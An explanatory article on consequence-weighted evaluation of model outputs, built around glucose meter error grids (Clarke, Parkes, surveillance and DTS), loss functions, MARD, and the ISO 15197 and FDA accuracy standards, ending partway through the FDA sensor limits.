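# Error grids and consequence-weighted evaluation of model outputs

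## Why errors of the same size can differ in consequence

Consequence-weighted evaluation scores the outputs of a measuring device, forecasting program or language model by the harm their errors would do if someone acted on them. Most widely used scores count errors or average their size, so a mistake that could put someone in hospital affects the score no more than an equally large mistake that nobody would notice.

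Diabetes researchers met this problem early, because people with diabetes choose their own treatment based on glucose meter readings. Clarke, Cox and colleagues (1987), in *Evaluating clinical accuracy of systems for self-monitoring of blood glucose*, objected that most studies of home meters measured accuracy in ways that might not be clinically useful. They proposed an error grid, a chart that plots each meter reading against a reference value, which the evaluator treats as true, and is divided into zones by the clinical risk of acting on the reading. Leung, Forlenza and colleagues (2023), in *Noninvasive Glucose Sensing In Vivo*, still describe the Clarke grid as the measure of clinical accuracy that diabetes researchers use most.

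### Acting on a glucose reading

Glucose is the sugar that blood carries to the body's cells, and American clinicians measure it in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Insulin, a hormone from the pancreas, moves glucose from the blood into the cells. In type 1 diabetes the pancreas makes little or no insulin, so people have to take it themselves and work out how much they need. They generally aim to keep their glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Below 70, they need sugar. *Treatment of Low Blood Sugar (Hypoglycemia)*, a patient guide from the CDC, the US public health agency, advises taking 15 grams of carbohydrate, waiting 15 minutes and testing again, and repeating these steps until the low has passed. Above 180, they may instead need rapid-acting insulin, but too large a dose can push glucose too low. The hospital system UCLA Health tells patients that a low within about four hours of eating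 may mean they took too much insulin.

Low and high blood glucose cause harm at different speeds. According to the American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024), symptoms of too little glucose in the brain begin to appear below 54 mg/dL, and the person needs to act immediately. Severe low glucose can progress to loss of consciousness, seizure, coma or death. Prolonged high glucose damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves, typically over years.

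Highs matter too. In the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, a randomised trial in type 1 diabetes, intensive treatment cut the rates at which such complications developed and progressed by 50 to 76 percent. The treatment also made lows more frequent, as Leung and colleagues point out. A meter that always erred toward low readings would not solve the problem, because its owner would miss fewer lows but leave more highs untreated.

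### Scores that depend only on size or number

A loss function is a rule that takes an output and its reference value and returns a number, larger for a worse output. Write $y$ for the reference value, $\hat{y}$ for the output and $e = \hat{y} - y$ for the error. Squared error is $e^2$ and absolute error is $|e|$. Squaring makes large errors count for disproportionately more: an error of 30 costs 2.25 times as much as an error of 20 under squared error, and 1.5 times as much under absolute error. Averaging the squared errors over $N$ cases and taking the square root gives the root mean squared error, or RMSE, the usual score for numerical predictions:

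$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{e_1^2 + e_2^2 + \dots + e_N^2}{N}}$$

Here $e_1$ to $e_N$ are the errors in the $N$ cases. The square root returns the result to the original units, so an RMSE for glucose is in mg/dL. *FedGlu* (2024) evaluates its glucose forecasts with RMSE for the size of the errors and the Clarke grid for their clinical meaning.

Squared and absolute error are symmetric losses in two senses. The penalty does not depend on the error's sign, so a prediction that is 20 too high gets the same penalty as one that is 20 too low. It also does not depend on the true value, so a prediction that is 20 too high gets the same penalty whether the true value is 60 or 210.

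Accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct, is symmetric in a cruder way because it counts every error the same, whatever its size. If a program only has to label each moment "low" or "not low", accuracy penalizes a missed low and a false alarm equally.

The mean absolute relative difference (MARD), a popular measure of glucose sensor accuracy, divides each absolute error by its reference value before averaging. An error of 20 mg/dL therefore counts 3.5 times as much at a reference value of 60 mg/dL as at 210 mg/dL. This adjusts crudely for range but doesn't distinguish between readings that are too high and readings that are too low.

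### Equal errors on the Clarke grid

Suppose a person's true glucose is 60 mg/dL, which is low. One meter shows 40 and another shows 80. Both are off by 20, so their absolute, squared and relative errors are the same. Someone who sees 40 eats sugar, which is the right response. But 80 is inside the target range, so someone who sees it has no reason from the meter to act, and the low continues.

If the true value is 210 and the reading is 240, the error is larger, but both values are high and suggest treatment with insulin. The dose might be somewhat too large, though the kind of treatment stays the same.

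The table sets out these three cases and two more from the high end of the scale. Its zones follow the rules in *Clarke and Parkes (Consensus) error grid analysis*, a package for the statistical language R that puts the 1987 criteria into code. Zone A means clinically accurate, B means wrong without leading to inappropriate treatment, and D means a dangerous failure to detect a low or a high. (C covers errors that prompt unnecessary treatment, and E covers errors that prompt the opposite of the right treatment.)

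| True value | Reading | Error | Squared error | Relative error | Clarke zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | −20 | 400 | 33% | A |
| 60 | 80 | +20 | 400 | 33% | D |
| 210 | 240 | +30 | 900 | 14% | A |
| 250 | 170 | −80 | 6,400 | 32% | D |
| 250 | 330 | +80 | 6,400 | 32% | B |

Of the errors in the first three rows, reading 210 as 240 has the largest squared error, but it is one of the two that are harmless on the grid.

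The first row shows that the grid is itself a simplification. A reading of 40 is below 55, the CDC's threshold for severely low blood sugar, at which people may be unable to treat themselves and injectable glucagon is the best treatment. Someone whose glucose is really 60 might therefore treat an ordinary low as an emergency. If a true 40 reads as 60, the pair still falls in zone A, although the person's problem is more urgent than the meter shows. In this corner of the grid, a zone A reading indicates the right kind of action but not necessarily the right urgency.

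### Direction, range and case

An asymmetric loss is any penalty that differs between errors of equal size. The difference can come from three sources, which discussions of "unequal error costs" often conflate.

The simplest reason is that the direction of an error can matter, with too high being worse than too low, or the reverse. The two readings of a true value of 60 differ only in direction.

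Errors of the same size can have different consequences depending on the range in which they fall. *A function approximation approach to the prediction of blood glucose levels* (2021) evaluates forecasts separately in the low, normal and high ranges because an error in the low range has very different consequences from one elsewhere. It uses the Prediction Error-Grid Analysis, which also compares the forecast direction and speed of glucose change with the actual direction and speed.

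A risk formula in common medical use puts numbers on the difference. Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, use it to judge insulin doses by the glucose levels that follow:

$$\text{risk}(g) = 10\,f(g)^2, \qquad f(g) = 1.509\left[(\ln g)^{1.084} - 5.381\right]$$

Here $g$ is glucose in mg/dL. Levels of 60 and 210 have almost equal risk scores, about 13.6 and 13.7. A fall from 60 to 40 raises the score to about 36, while a rise from 210 to 240 raises it only to about 20. Although the formula scores the patient's actual glucose rather than the error in a reading, it shows why errors that let low glucose fall further deserve more attention than somewhat larger errors when glucose is high.

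Which direction of error is more dangerous also depends on the true glucose value. At 60, a reading that is too high is more dangerous. At 250, a reading that is too low is more dangerous, because a reading of 170 looks acceptable and hides the high glucose, while an equally wrong reading of 330 still calls for insulin. A loss that doubled the penalty for every overestimate would therefore penalize the more dangerous error more heavily at the low end, but the less dangerous one at the high end. The penalty needs to depend on both the direction of the error and the true value.

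The third source of difference is the stakes of the question, which don't depend on where an answer falls on a scale. Suppose a language model gives a wrong dose for a drug and a wrong release date for a film. Both errors count equally against the model's accuracy, but a patient may act on the wrong dose, while the wrong date will harm hardly anybody.

The same true and reported glucose values can have different consequences depending on the patient and the timing. The American Diabetes Association notes that clinically significant lows are rare among people whose diabetes drugs do not include insulin, sulfonylureas or meglitinides (the last two are pills that can also cause lows). It also notes that some people with long-standing diabetes no longer feel the usual warning symptoms. A reading of 80 when the true value is 60 is worse for someone who cannot feel the low. Namazi and Shakeri evaluate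 forecasts separately for the hour after a bolus (a single larger dose of insulin), because the insulin is still active then and a missed warning has the gravest consequences.

### Severity, weight and expected cost

Severity is how bad an error would be if someone acted on it. It is distinct from how often the error occurs, and confusing the two causes problems because a severe error may be very rare and a mild one may happen every day.

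A consequence weight sets how much an error counts in the score, based on the harm expected from it. Weight usually rises with severity, but a severe error can carry less weight if few people would act on it. For example, acting on a mistaken glucose reading of 20 mg/dL could be harmful, but if the person feels perfectly well, the reading would probably prompt a second test first. The expected harm is therefore smaller than the severity alone suggests.

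Expected cost is the average consequence weight over a stated set of cases. If the possible outcomes are numbered $k = 1, \dots, K$, with $p_k$ the frequency of outcome $k$ and $w_k$ its weight, then

$$\text{expected cost} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\, w_k$$

If every correct output has a weight of 0 and every wrong one has a weight of 1, the sum is the error rate, or one minus accuracy. Counting every error equally is therefore a choice of weights, even if nobody made it deliberately.

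In a hypothetical set of 1,000 readings, meter P makes 95 harmless errors and 5 dangerous ones, while meter Q makes 30 harmless errors and 20 dangerous ones. Q is more accurate, at 95 percent against P's 90 percent. But if harmless errors have a weight of 1 and dangerous errors a weight of 10, P has the lower average penalty per reading, at $0.095 \times 1 + 0.005 \times 10 = 0.145$ against $0.030 \times 1 + 0.020 \times 10 = 0.230$ for Q. This change of order is called a rank reversal, and it depends on the weights. Q still ranks higher if a dangerous error counts for less than about 4.3 harmless ones.

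The stated set of cases matters as much as the weights. For many adults who wear a continuous glucose sensor, the American Diabetes Association recommends spending less than 4 percent of the time below 70 mg/dL. A forecaster whose error is exactly 10 mg/dL on every reading has an RMSE of 10. A second forecaster has the same error on 96 percent of readings but overestimates by 20 mg/dL on the other 4 percent, which are all the lows in the data and fall between 50 and 69 mg/dL. It misses every low because it predicts at least 70 mg/dL each time. Yet its RMSE is $\sqrt{0.96 \times 100 + 0.04 \times 400}$, or about 10.6, and a difference of 0.6 mg/dL would be easy to dismiss.

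### Does weighting change the ranking, and can it guide training?

Whether weighting errors by consequence changes which model ranks best is an empirical question. *Investigation of the Accuracy of 18 Marketed Blood Glucose Monitors* (2018) compared several accuracy metrics, including the share of readings with no clinical risk on a newer error grid, and found that they ranked the meters almost identically. A natural explanation is that a meter with smaller errors overall usually makes fewer errors of every kind, in which case the choice of weights hardly matters. But the share of risk-free readings treats all other readings alike, however dangerous, so two meters could have the same share and still differ in how many serious errors they make.

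There is more reason to expect rankings to reverse among forecasters, since one model may handle steady stretches well and another may be better at anticipating lows. Namazi and Shakeri found models that detected more than 90 percent of lows across a whole test set but still failed badly in the hour after a bolus. A good overall figure can therefore hide a dangerous weakness, though showing that a different model would have been the better choice requires a further comparison.

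Developers also have to decide whether to weight errors by their consequences during training, when a model is adjusted repeatedly to reduce its loss on known examples. The training loss doesn't have to match the one used in the final evaluation. Adding consequence weights to it seems the direct way to get fewer dangerous errors, but it also changes what the outputs mean. If the loss penalizes missed lows far more than false alarms, training will push a glucose forecaster's predictions downward near the low range, and a forecast of 65 may no longer be the model's best estimate of the patient's glucose. The patient gets fewer missed lows but more needless alarms, which are also a burden. Namazi and Shakeri take three false alarms a day as the most that is clinically acceptable. A developer can instead train the model to give its best estimate with an accurate measure of its uncertainty. The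 consequences are then taken into account afterwards, when someone sets the probability of a low at which the alarm should sound. This allows the weights to differ between patients without retraining the model.

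## How glucose error grids assign risk

Error grids rate the risk of an error by comparing what someone would do on seeing the reading with what they would do if they knew the true value. Diabetes researchers have built four main grids on this idea since 1987. They differ mostly in whose opinion sets the borders between risk zones and in how abruptly the risk changes at a border.

### The Clarke grid (1987)

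Clarke and four co-authors drew the first grid's borders themselves in *Evaluating clinical accuracy of systems for self-monitoring of blood glucose*. They considered the reading, the reference value, the relative difference between them and how much that difference matters clinically. They assumed that people try to correct any reading outside the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, and that a true value below 70 or above 240 needs treatment.

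These assumptions lead to the rules below, where $y$ is the reference value and $\hat{y}$ is the reading, both in mg/dL. A pair belongs to the first row whose rule it meets. The rule for zone A follows *Effects of pH, lactate, hematocrit and potassium level*, a study of glucose sensors in a children's intensive care unit.

| Zone | Rule | Treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| A | $\hat{y}$ within 20% of $y$, or both below 70 | None |
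| E | $y \le 70$ and $\hat{y} \ge 180$, or $y \ge 180$ and $\hat{y} \le 70$ | Treating a low as a high, or a high as a low |
| D | $y < 70$ or $y > 240$, with $\hat{y}$ from 70 to 180 | Leaving a low or a high untreated |
| C | $\hat{y} > y + 110$, or $\hat{y} < 1.4\,(y - 130)$ with $y$ from 130 to 180 | Overcorrecting an acceptable value |
| B | Any other pair | None of consequence |

Six pairs show how the rules work, and where they work badly.

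| True value | Reading | Relative error | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 130 | 30% | B |
| 150 | 270 | 80% | C |
| 60 | 72 | 20% | A |
| 60 | 73 | 22% | D |
| 239 | 71 | 70% | B |
| 239 | 69 | 71% | E |

At a true value of 60 mg/dL, the zone changes from A (clinically accurate) to D (dangerous) as soon as the reading passes 72, with no B or C in between. A difference of 1 mg/dL, far smaller than the error of any home meter, can therefore move a reading from A to D. The patient's behavior doesn't change at 72. Someone who sees 71 has no more reason to eat sugar than someone who sees 73, since both readings are inside the target range. Readings from 70 to 72 are in zone A only because they are within 20 percent of the true value.

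The jump is even larger when the true glucose level is 239 mg/dL. With a reading of 71, the person misses a level well above the target range, but the pair lands in zone B because the grid classes a missed high as dangerous only above 240. If the reading drops to 69, the pair moves to zone E because the person may eat sugar and push their glucose even higher. It's hard to believe that a difference of 2 mg/dL separates a harmless error from the worst kind, even though the wrong treatment is worse than no treatment.

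The zone letters also don't form a clear scale of harm. An error in zone D isn't always worse than one in zone C. A needless insulin dose (zone C) could be more dangerous than a few untreated hours at 250 mg/dL (zone D).

### The Parkes grid (2000)

The Parkes grid, or consensus grid, replaced the judgment of five authors with a survey. In 1994, a hundred physicians with expertise in diabetes assigned possible meter errors to five categories of risk, once for patients with type 1 diabetes and once for patients with type 2. In type 2 diabetes, the body responds poorly to insulin, and many patients don't inject it. According to *The Progress of Glucose Monitoring*, a review of measuring techniques, the grid has two versions because people with type 2 diabetes can tolerate larger errors.

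The survey also changed what the letters mean, so that each marks a more serious error than the one before, whichever way the treatment goes wrong. *Evaluation of commercial point-of-care glucometers for detection and monitoring of neonatal hypoglycemia*, which tests meters for use with newborns, gives the definitions. An error in zone B has little or no effect on the clinical outcome. An error in zone C changes what people do and is likely to affect the outcome, one in D could carry significant risk, and one in E could have dangerous consequences.

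On the chart, zone A runs along the diagonal, where the reading and reference value agree. Zones B, C and D follow in order on both sides of it. Zone E lies only on the upper side, where the meter shows a high value while glucose is low. The chart has eight areas in total, with no direct boundary between A and D or between B and E.

Error grids with different borders can rate the same readings differently. On readings that 152 patients took themselves, the Parkes grid for type 1 diabetes rated 98.6 percent as clinically acceptable, while the Clarke grid rated 95 percent acceptable. The share rated unacceptable was more than two thirds lower on the Parkes grid. A figure for clinical accuracy therefore means little unless the evaluator names the grid.

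The two Parkes charts turned out to be similar, which weakens the case for having both. They are also dated. *Experimental and probabilistic model validation of ultrasonic MEMS transceiver*, a paper on a new glucose sensor, points out that the survey was done within a year of the publication of the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, before insulin analogues (modified insulins that act faster or last longer than the natural hormone) were available. What a physician in 1994 thought a patient would do at 200 mg/dL may not describe what patients do now.

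### The surveillance error grid (2014)

In *The surveillance error grid* (2014), Klonoff, Lias and colleagues, including both Clarke and Parkes, presented the third grid, which they built because they thought existing grids relied on out-of-date medical practice. They surveyed 206 diabetes clinicians to create it and intended it for checking meters already on the market.

To build the surveillance error grid, its developers wrote four patient scenarios, two for type 1 diabetes and two for type 2, and each clinician rated two of them (Kovatchev, Wakeman and Breton, 2014, *Computing the Surveillance Error Grid Analysis*). Clinicians first gave the range of glucose values that would call for each of five actions: emergency treatment for a low, sugar by mouth, no action, insulin (or exercise and less food), and emergency treatment for a high. They then rated the risk of taking one action when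 the true value called for another, from 0 (none) to 4 (extreme).

These answers determine a risk for any pair of true and measured values. If the true value is 60 and the reading is 80, the computer looks up the action each clinician assigned to 60 and to 80, finds that clinician's risk rating for the mismatch, and averages the ratings across all 412 responses. Repeating this for every pair of whole numbers from 20 to 600 gives 581 × 581, or 337,561, risk ratings. The calculation produces this many ratings even though no clinician judged the difference between a reading of 80 and one of 81.

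Averaging clinicians' risk ratings removes the sudden jumps because clinicians stop treating at different readings. Suppose four clinicians would all give sugar at a reading of 60, but would stop giving it at 65, 70, 75 and 80 respectively. Each rates a missed low as a 2. If the true value is 60 and the reading is 68, one clinician would miss the low, so the average risk is 0.5. The average rises to 1.0 at a reading of 72, 1.5 at 78, and 2.0 from 80 upward. With 412 responses, the steps are so small that the risk rises almost smoothly.

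The smooth score is an average of clinicians' ratings, so it doesn't show how much they disagreed. A score of 1 could mean that every clinician saw a slight risk, or that a quarter of them saw an extreme risk and the rest saw none. A regulator might well want to treat those cases differently.

The software sorts the scores into eight bands for reporting. A score up to 0.5 counts as no risk, each further half point is a new band, and anything above 3.5 counts as extreme risk. The software also reports overestimates and underestimates separately, since a reading that is too high can lead to low blood glucose and one that is too low can lead to high blood glucose.

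The developers checked whether one grid could serve everyone. The borders were consistent across the four scenarios, and clinicians who treat adults did not differ significantly in their responses from those who treat children. American clinicians drew slightly different borders than clinicians elsewhere, but the panel decided that this did not justify separate grids. The panel therefore dropped the Parkes grid's division by type of diabetes.

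### The Diabetes Technology Society grid (2024)

All three grids came from work on fingerstick meters, which measure glucose in a drop of blood when the user chooses to test. Many people now wear a continuous sensor under the skin that reports a value every few minutes. In 2024 the Diabetes Technology Society (DTS), a nonprofit that had also led work on the surveillance grid, published a single grid for both kinds of device.

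For *The Diabetes Technology Society Error Grid and Trend Accuracy Matrix*, Klonoff, Freckmann and colleagues convened 89 experts, who straightened the borders of the surveillance grid and returned to five zones, A to E. The straight borders make it easy to classify a pair of measured and reference values. But the new grid lacks the surveillance grid's fine scale, so two pairs on either side of a border again get different letters, however close they are.

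In combined data from 18 fingerstick meters, the revision moved only 2.6 percent of pairs between zones A and B compared with the 2014 grid, in equal numbers each way. According to the study of meters for newborns, the border between A and B is also very close to the one on the Parkes grid, and both grids would have led to the same conclusions in that study. Experts surveyed in 1994 and experts convened thirty years later therefore put the limit of the harmless zone in nearly the same place, despite large changes in treatment.

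### How much zone A adds to MARD

Klonoff and colleagues also compared the grid with MARD, a simpler accuracy measure, using 22 studies of fingerstick meters and nine of continuous sensors. MARD was about 0.33 percentage points lower for each additional percentage point of readings in zone A, so a device with 95 percent of its readings in zone A would typically have a MARD about 3.3 points lower than one with 85 percent.

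A link of this size is roughly what arithmetic alone would produce. Suppose a device's relative errors follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ percent, and zone A covers errors of up to 20 percent, as it mostly does on the Clarke grid. Then

$$\mathrm{MARD} = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80\,\sigma, \qquad \text{share in zone A} = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{20}{\sigma}\right) - 1$$

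where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. A MARD of 8 percent puts about 95 percent of readings in zone A, and a MARD of 12 percent puts about 82 percent there. Each extra 1 percent in zone A goes with a MARD about 0.29 points lower, close to the DTS figure, though nothing in the calculation concerns treatment or harm.

The formula also fits real readings fairly well. In *Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring Shows High Accuracy within 6 Hours*, sensor readings differed from laboratory values by 14.4 percent on average. For that average difference, the formula predicts that 73 percent of readings will fall in zone A of the Clarke grid, and 74.8 percent did.

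The share of readings in zone A is therefore mostly another way of stating average accuracy. It is easier to explain to a patient than mean absolute relative difference (MARD), but it will rarely distinguish two devices with the same MARD. There may be exceptions, such as a device with many tiny errors and a few huge ones, because a slope doesn't show how far individual devices fall from the line.

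Evaluators often report zones A and B together, which discards the distinction between them. *Accuracy of a novel calibratable real-time continuous glucose monitoring device* compared sensors on a Parkes grid in people outside hospital. One sensor had 70 percent of readings in zone A and another had 88 percent, but both had about 99 percent in A and B combined. In *Accuracy of continuous glucose monitoring during noncardiac surgery*, the mean absolute relative difference (MARD) fell from 18 percent before surgery to 12 percent the next morning, while more than 98 percent of readings stayed in the low-to-moderate risk range of the DTS grid throughout.

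A grid can add information mainly through the unsafe fraction, the share of readings in zones C to E. Kovatchev and colleagues simulated meters of different quality and scored about 3,330 readings from each on the surveillance grid. When the share of readings outside the accuracy limits of ISO 15197, the international standard for home meters, rose from 5 to 25 percent, the share with any risk also rose about fivefold, from 3.2 to 15.8 percent, but the number with moderate or worse risk rose more than elevenfold, from 4 to 46. The simulated errors imitated the distributions of real meters, so the risk from a device with an unusual error pattern could differ even more from what its average accuracy suggests.

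Unsafe readings are rare, so small studies provide little evidence about them. *Continuous interstitial glucose monitoring in diabetic and non-diabetic critically ill patients* scored the same 160 pairs on three grids. The Clarke grid put 78 percent in zone A and the Parkes grid 76 percent, with everything else in B. The surveillance grid rated 84 percent as free of risk and one reading, in the low range, as a moderate risk, the highest rating it gave. Both older grids had placed that reading in zone A or B, which count as acceptable.

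A sensor that gives no unsafe readings in a sample of 160 may still give some in use. If the readings were independent, a sensor with a true unsafe fraction of almost 2 percent would give none in 160 readings one time in twenty. Repeated readings from the same patients resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger. A sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, of which about six would be unsafe if the fraction were 2 percent.

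### Why trends need their own grid

Continuous sensors also show whether glucose is rising or falling and how fast, usually with an arrow. Suppose someone's glucose is 90 mg/dL and falling by 2 mg/dL a minute. The sensor correctly shows 90, but its arrow indicates that glucose is steady. Every grid described so far would put this reading in zone A. The wearer sees no reason to eat, and their glucose will reach 60 in 15 minutes if the fall continues.

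Fast changes also distort the readings, because the sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which can lag behind glucose in the blood. If blood glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute and the sensor lags by seven minutes, it shows 74 mg/dL when the true value is 60, an error in zone D of the Clarke grid. But if the trend arrow points steeply down, the wearer may well eat sugar anyway, so the danger depends on both the reading and the arrow.

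Clarke's group proposed continuous glucose-error grid analysis in 2004 to deal with both problems. It uses two charts, the first of which resembles the Clarke grid, except that its borders shift when glucose is changing quickly, to allow for a seven-minute delay. The second plots the sensor's rate of change against the true rate, with zone A for similar rates and zone E for a sensor that shows glucose moving in the opposite direction. The evaluator then combines the two results separately for low, normal and high glucose. A reading with an acceptable value but a badly wrong rate can count as a benign error if the wrong rate is unlikely to lead to harmful treatment in that range.

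The method proved hard to use for comparing sensors. When researchers tested two sensors on 13 people with type 1 diabetes, the first detected 75 percent of lows and the second 56 percent. The first also scored better on MARD and the ordinary Clarke grid. But the combined analysis showed no difference between them. It rated 57 percent of the first sensor's readings during lows as acceptable, and 60 percent of the second's. The trial was small, but a safety measure that misses such a large difference in detecting lows fails at its main purpose.

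The result also depended on the time between the readings used to calculate each rate. For the better sensor, 95 percent of rates fell in zones A and B when readings were 15 minutes apart, but only 80 percent did when they were 3 minutes apart. Random error explains much of this difference. If the error changes by 6 mg/dL from one reading to the next, the calculated rate shifts by 0.4 mg/dL a minute over 15 minutes but by 2 mg/dL a minute over 3 minutes, which is enough to make steady glucose look as if it were falling fast.

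The 2024 DTS grid uses one chart for the accuracy of glucose values and a separate trend accuracy matrix, which compares the sensor's trend indicator with the trend in the reference values and has five categories of risk. The matrix is closer to what wearers act on, since they see an arrow rather than a rate to one decimal place. Evaluators still have to work out the true trend from successive blood samples, so they still have to choose the interval between samples.

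### Error grids for other tests

The method isn't specific to glucose. To build a grid for another test, a developer lists the actions that a result can prompt and the range of values that calls for each, then asks experts how harmful it would be to take each action when another was right. The developer uses their ratings to draw the grid's borders. *Constructing and Interpreting an Error Grid for Quantitative Measurement Procedures*, by Killeen, Ladwig and colleagues, gives general recommendations for building and using error grids. The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute publishes this guideline as EP27, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognizes it as a standard that manufacturers can use to satisfy a regulatory requirement.

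The same error in a blood pressure reading can be trivial or dangerous. *Oscillometric versus invasive blood pressure measurement in patients with shock* uses a grid with five zones, from no risk to dangerous, based on the opinions of 25 experts. If a cuff shows a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) of 100 mmHg when the true value is 80, the error is clinically irrelevant. If it shows 70 when the true value is 50, the error is also 20 mmHg, but it can hide a dangerous drop in pressure. The experts were mainly anesthesiologists who work in operating rooms, according to *Photoplethysmography-Based Blood Pressure Monitoring Could Improve Patient Outcome during Anesthesia Induction*. Their grid fits an operating room better than a home, where nobody is ready to give drugs to raise the pressure.

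A glucose error grid made for one group of patients may not suit another. Children with congenital hyperinsulinism produce too much insulin and are prone to dangerously low glucose, so the low end of the scale matters most for them. *The hypoglycaemia error grid* describes a grid for these children, based on a survey of consultants at the two UK specialist services. The developers counted anything under 63 mg/dL as low, limited the chart to values up to 180 mg/dL, and averaged the consultants' ratings over 10,000 combinations of sensor and meter values. No comparable grid exists for newborns in general. According to the study of meters for newborns, the adult grids may misjudge the accuracy newborns need.

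Some charts are called error grids but set their zones by accuracy alone, without considering how an error would affect clinical decisions. *Level of agreement of point-of-care and laboratory HbA1c measurements* uses a three-zone grid for HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months. Zone A covers any result within 10 percent of the laboratory value. The threshold for diagnosing diabetes is 6.5 percent, so a patient with a laboratory value of 6.3 and a point-of-care value of 6.6 would get a different diagnosis from each test, even though the pair falls in zone A.

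### Expert opinion and measured harm

The main objection to all these grids is that their borders are based on experts' beliefs about hypothetical patients. Nobody followed people who received wrong readings and counted the injuries. The surveyed clinicians also had to guess how patients would behave, since patients make most decisions about home readings themselves. A patient may ignore a surprising result, test again or take a dose that no clinician would recommend.

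Kovatchev and colleagues use the point about behavior to defend relying on clinicians' judgment. Even a very inaccurate reading only occasionally leads to the wrong treatment, because the decision also depends on the user's experience, habits and circumstances. They conclude that the best available approach is to combine the judgment of many practicing clinicians, who have seen how patients respond. Direct evidence would also be hard to collect, since researchers could hardly give patients false readings to see who is harmed, and serious injuries from ordinary meter errors are too rare to assign risk across a whole grid.

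This is a good argument for using expert opinion, but it doesn't show that the opinions are right. The agreement among the 206 clinicians makes it unlikely that the borders reflect a few people's quirks, but most clinicians could still share a mistake, for example about how often patients retest before taking insulin.

In experiments on simulated patients cited by Kovatchev and colleagues, most measures of glucose control worsened once a meter's permitted error passed a threshold somewhere between 10 and 15 percent, while HbA1c rose roughly in proportion to errors above 10 percent. These results support the idea that small errors do little harm, but they concern the overall size of errors and don't test whether a particular pair belongs in zone C or zone D.

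Simulation could do more where software, rather than a person, acts on the reading. Torimoto and Okada (2026), in *Trends in accuracy management of continuous glucose monitoring systems*, describe accuracy as critical to safe treatment now that sensors also guide automated insulin delivery, in which a program adjusts the dose. A developer of such a system can calculate the dose that a wrong reading would produce and simulate the resulting glucose levels, with much less guesswork about human behavior. Someone would still have to judge how bad each outcome is.

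## Accuracy standards as pass-or-fail rules

An error grid shows how risky a device's errors are. Standards bodies and regulators decide whether the device is good enough to sell by setting a list of limits, and a device that misses any one of them fails, however well it does on the others. If a maker reports only an average, such as MARD or expected cost, it can offset a few dangerous readings by making thousands of harmless ones slightly more accurate.

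The drawback of a pass-or-fail rule is that it doesn't distinguish between two meters that meet the standard, even if one makes ten times as many errors as the other.

### ISO 15197

The main standard for home meters is ISO 15197:2013, *In vitro diagnostic test systems*. At least 95 percent of a meter's results must be within 15 mg/dL of the reference value when that value is below 100 mg/dL, and within 15 percent when it is 100 mg/dL or higher. At least 99 percent of results must also fall in zones A and B of the consensus (Parkes) grid.

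The evaluator measures at least 100 blood samples twice with each of three manufacturing lots of test strips, which gives at least 600 results. Of 600 results, up to 30 may exceed the 15 mg/dL or 15 percent tolerance, but no more than six may fall outside zones A and B.

Good meters pass the accuracy standard easily. *System accuracy evaluation of the new blood glucose monitoring meter* (Azuma, Okuda and Saeger, 2025) reported that 598 of 600 results from a Japanese meter were within the tolerance and all 600 were in zone A. Two of the three authors worked for the meter's maker.

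In percentage terms, the tolerance is looser at low glucose values. At a true value of 50 mg/dL, an error of 15 mg/dL is 30 percent. A meter that shows 75 mg/dL when the true value is 60 is within the tolerance, even though the reading makes low blood sugar look normal and falls in zone D of the Clarke grid.

The previous edition, from 2003, allowed errors of 15 mg/dL below 75 mg/dL and 20 percent above that. These limits applied to only 95 percent of results, so the other 5 percent could be wrong by any amount. Lazarte's *More accurate self-testing results for diabetes patients with new ISO standard* lists the cut from 20 to 15 percent and the new 99 percent limit among the main changes. But the tolerance below 75 mg/dL stayed the same, so the revision tightened the limits on error size everywhere except in the range where low blood glucose is most likely to be missed.

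The standard requires 99 percent of results to fall in zones A and B, but it doesn't limit how far outside those zones the other 1 percent may fall. Krouwer, in *Why specifications for allowable glucose meter errors should include 100%*, points out that nobody would accept a nuclear power plant that ran without a meltdown 99 percent of the time. A meter with one zone E result among 125 samples would have an error rate of 0.8 percent and could pass. If that meter had 1 percent of the US market, which Krouwer puts at 7.9 billion results a year, the same rate would produce 632,000 dangerous results a year.

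In December 2024, ISO registered a project to revise its standard *In vitro diagnostic test systems*, and the comment period for the committee draft closed on March 12, 2026. The 2013 edition is still current.

### The FDA's criteria for home meters

In its 2020 guidance on home meters, the FDA calls the ISO criteria insufficient, partly because they don't adequately address low glucose. It recommends that 95 percent of results be within 15 percent of the reference value and 99 percent within 20 percent, across the meter's whole range. Zone A of the Clarke grid includes every result within 20 percent of the reference value, so a meter that meets the second limit has at least 99 percent of its results in zone A. ISO 15197 requires 99 percent only in zones A and B combined.

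The test conditions are also harder. At least 350 people without professional training test their own blood, using only the printed instructions. Because few of them will have very low or very high glucose at the time, the maker must also test at least 50 prepared samples below 80 mg/dL and 50 above 250 mg/dL.

With 350 results, at most three may be off by more than 20 percent, and the maker must explain each one, including why the error would not endanger users once people perform billions of tests. This comes closer to Krouwer's demand than a percentage does, because someone examines every large error individually.

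The guidance isn't legally binding, however, and the FDA may accept a meter that misses the criteria if the benefits of its other features compensate. This allows the kind of trade-off that a pass-or-fail rule is meant to prevent.

A maker whose meter is unreliable at very low glucose can also raise the bottom of the meter's measuring range, so that it displays "LOW" instead of a number below that point. This form of abstention is sensible because the user still knows to eat sugar. To stop makers from narrowing the range too far, the FDA expects a meter to measure accurately at least from 50 to 400 mg/dL, unless the maker can justify a different range.

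### Limits and bans for continuous sensors

The strictest US rule covers integrated continuous glucose monitors, sensors that can send their readings straight to other devices, including automated insulin systems. The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) put into the federal code (21 CFR 862.1355) the limits that the agency had applied since 2018. They depend on the sensor's reading:

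| Sensor reading (mg/dL) | Narrow band | Required share | Wide band | Required share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | ±15 mg/dL | over 85% | ±40 mg/dL | over 98% |
| 70 to 180 | ±15% | over 70% | ±40% | over 99% |
| Above 180 | ±15% | over 80% | ±40% | over 99% |
| Whole range | ±20% | over 87% | none | none |

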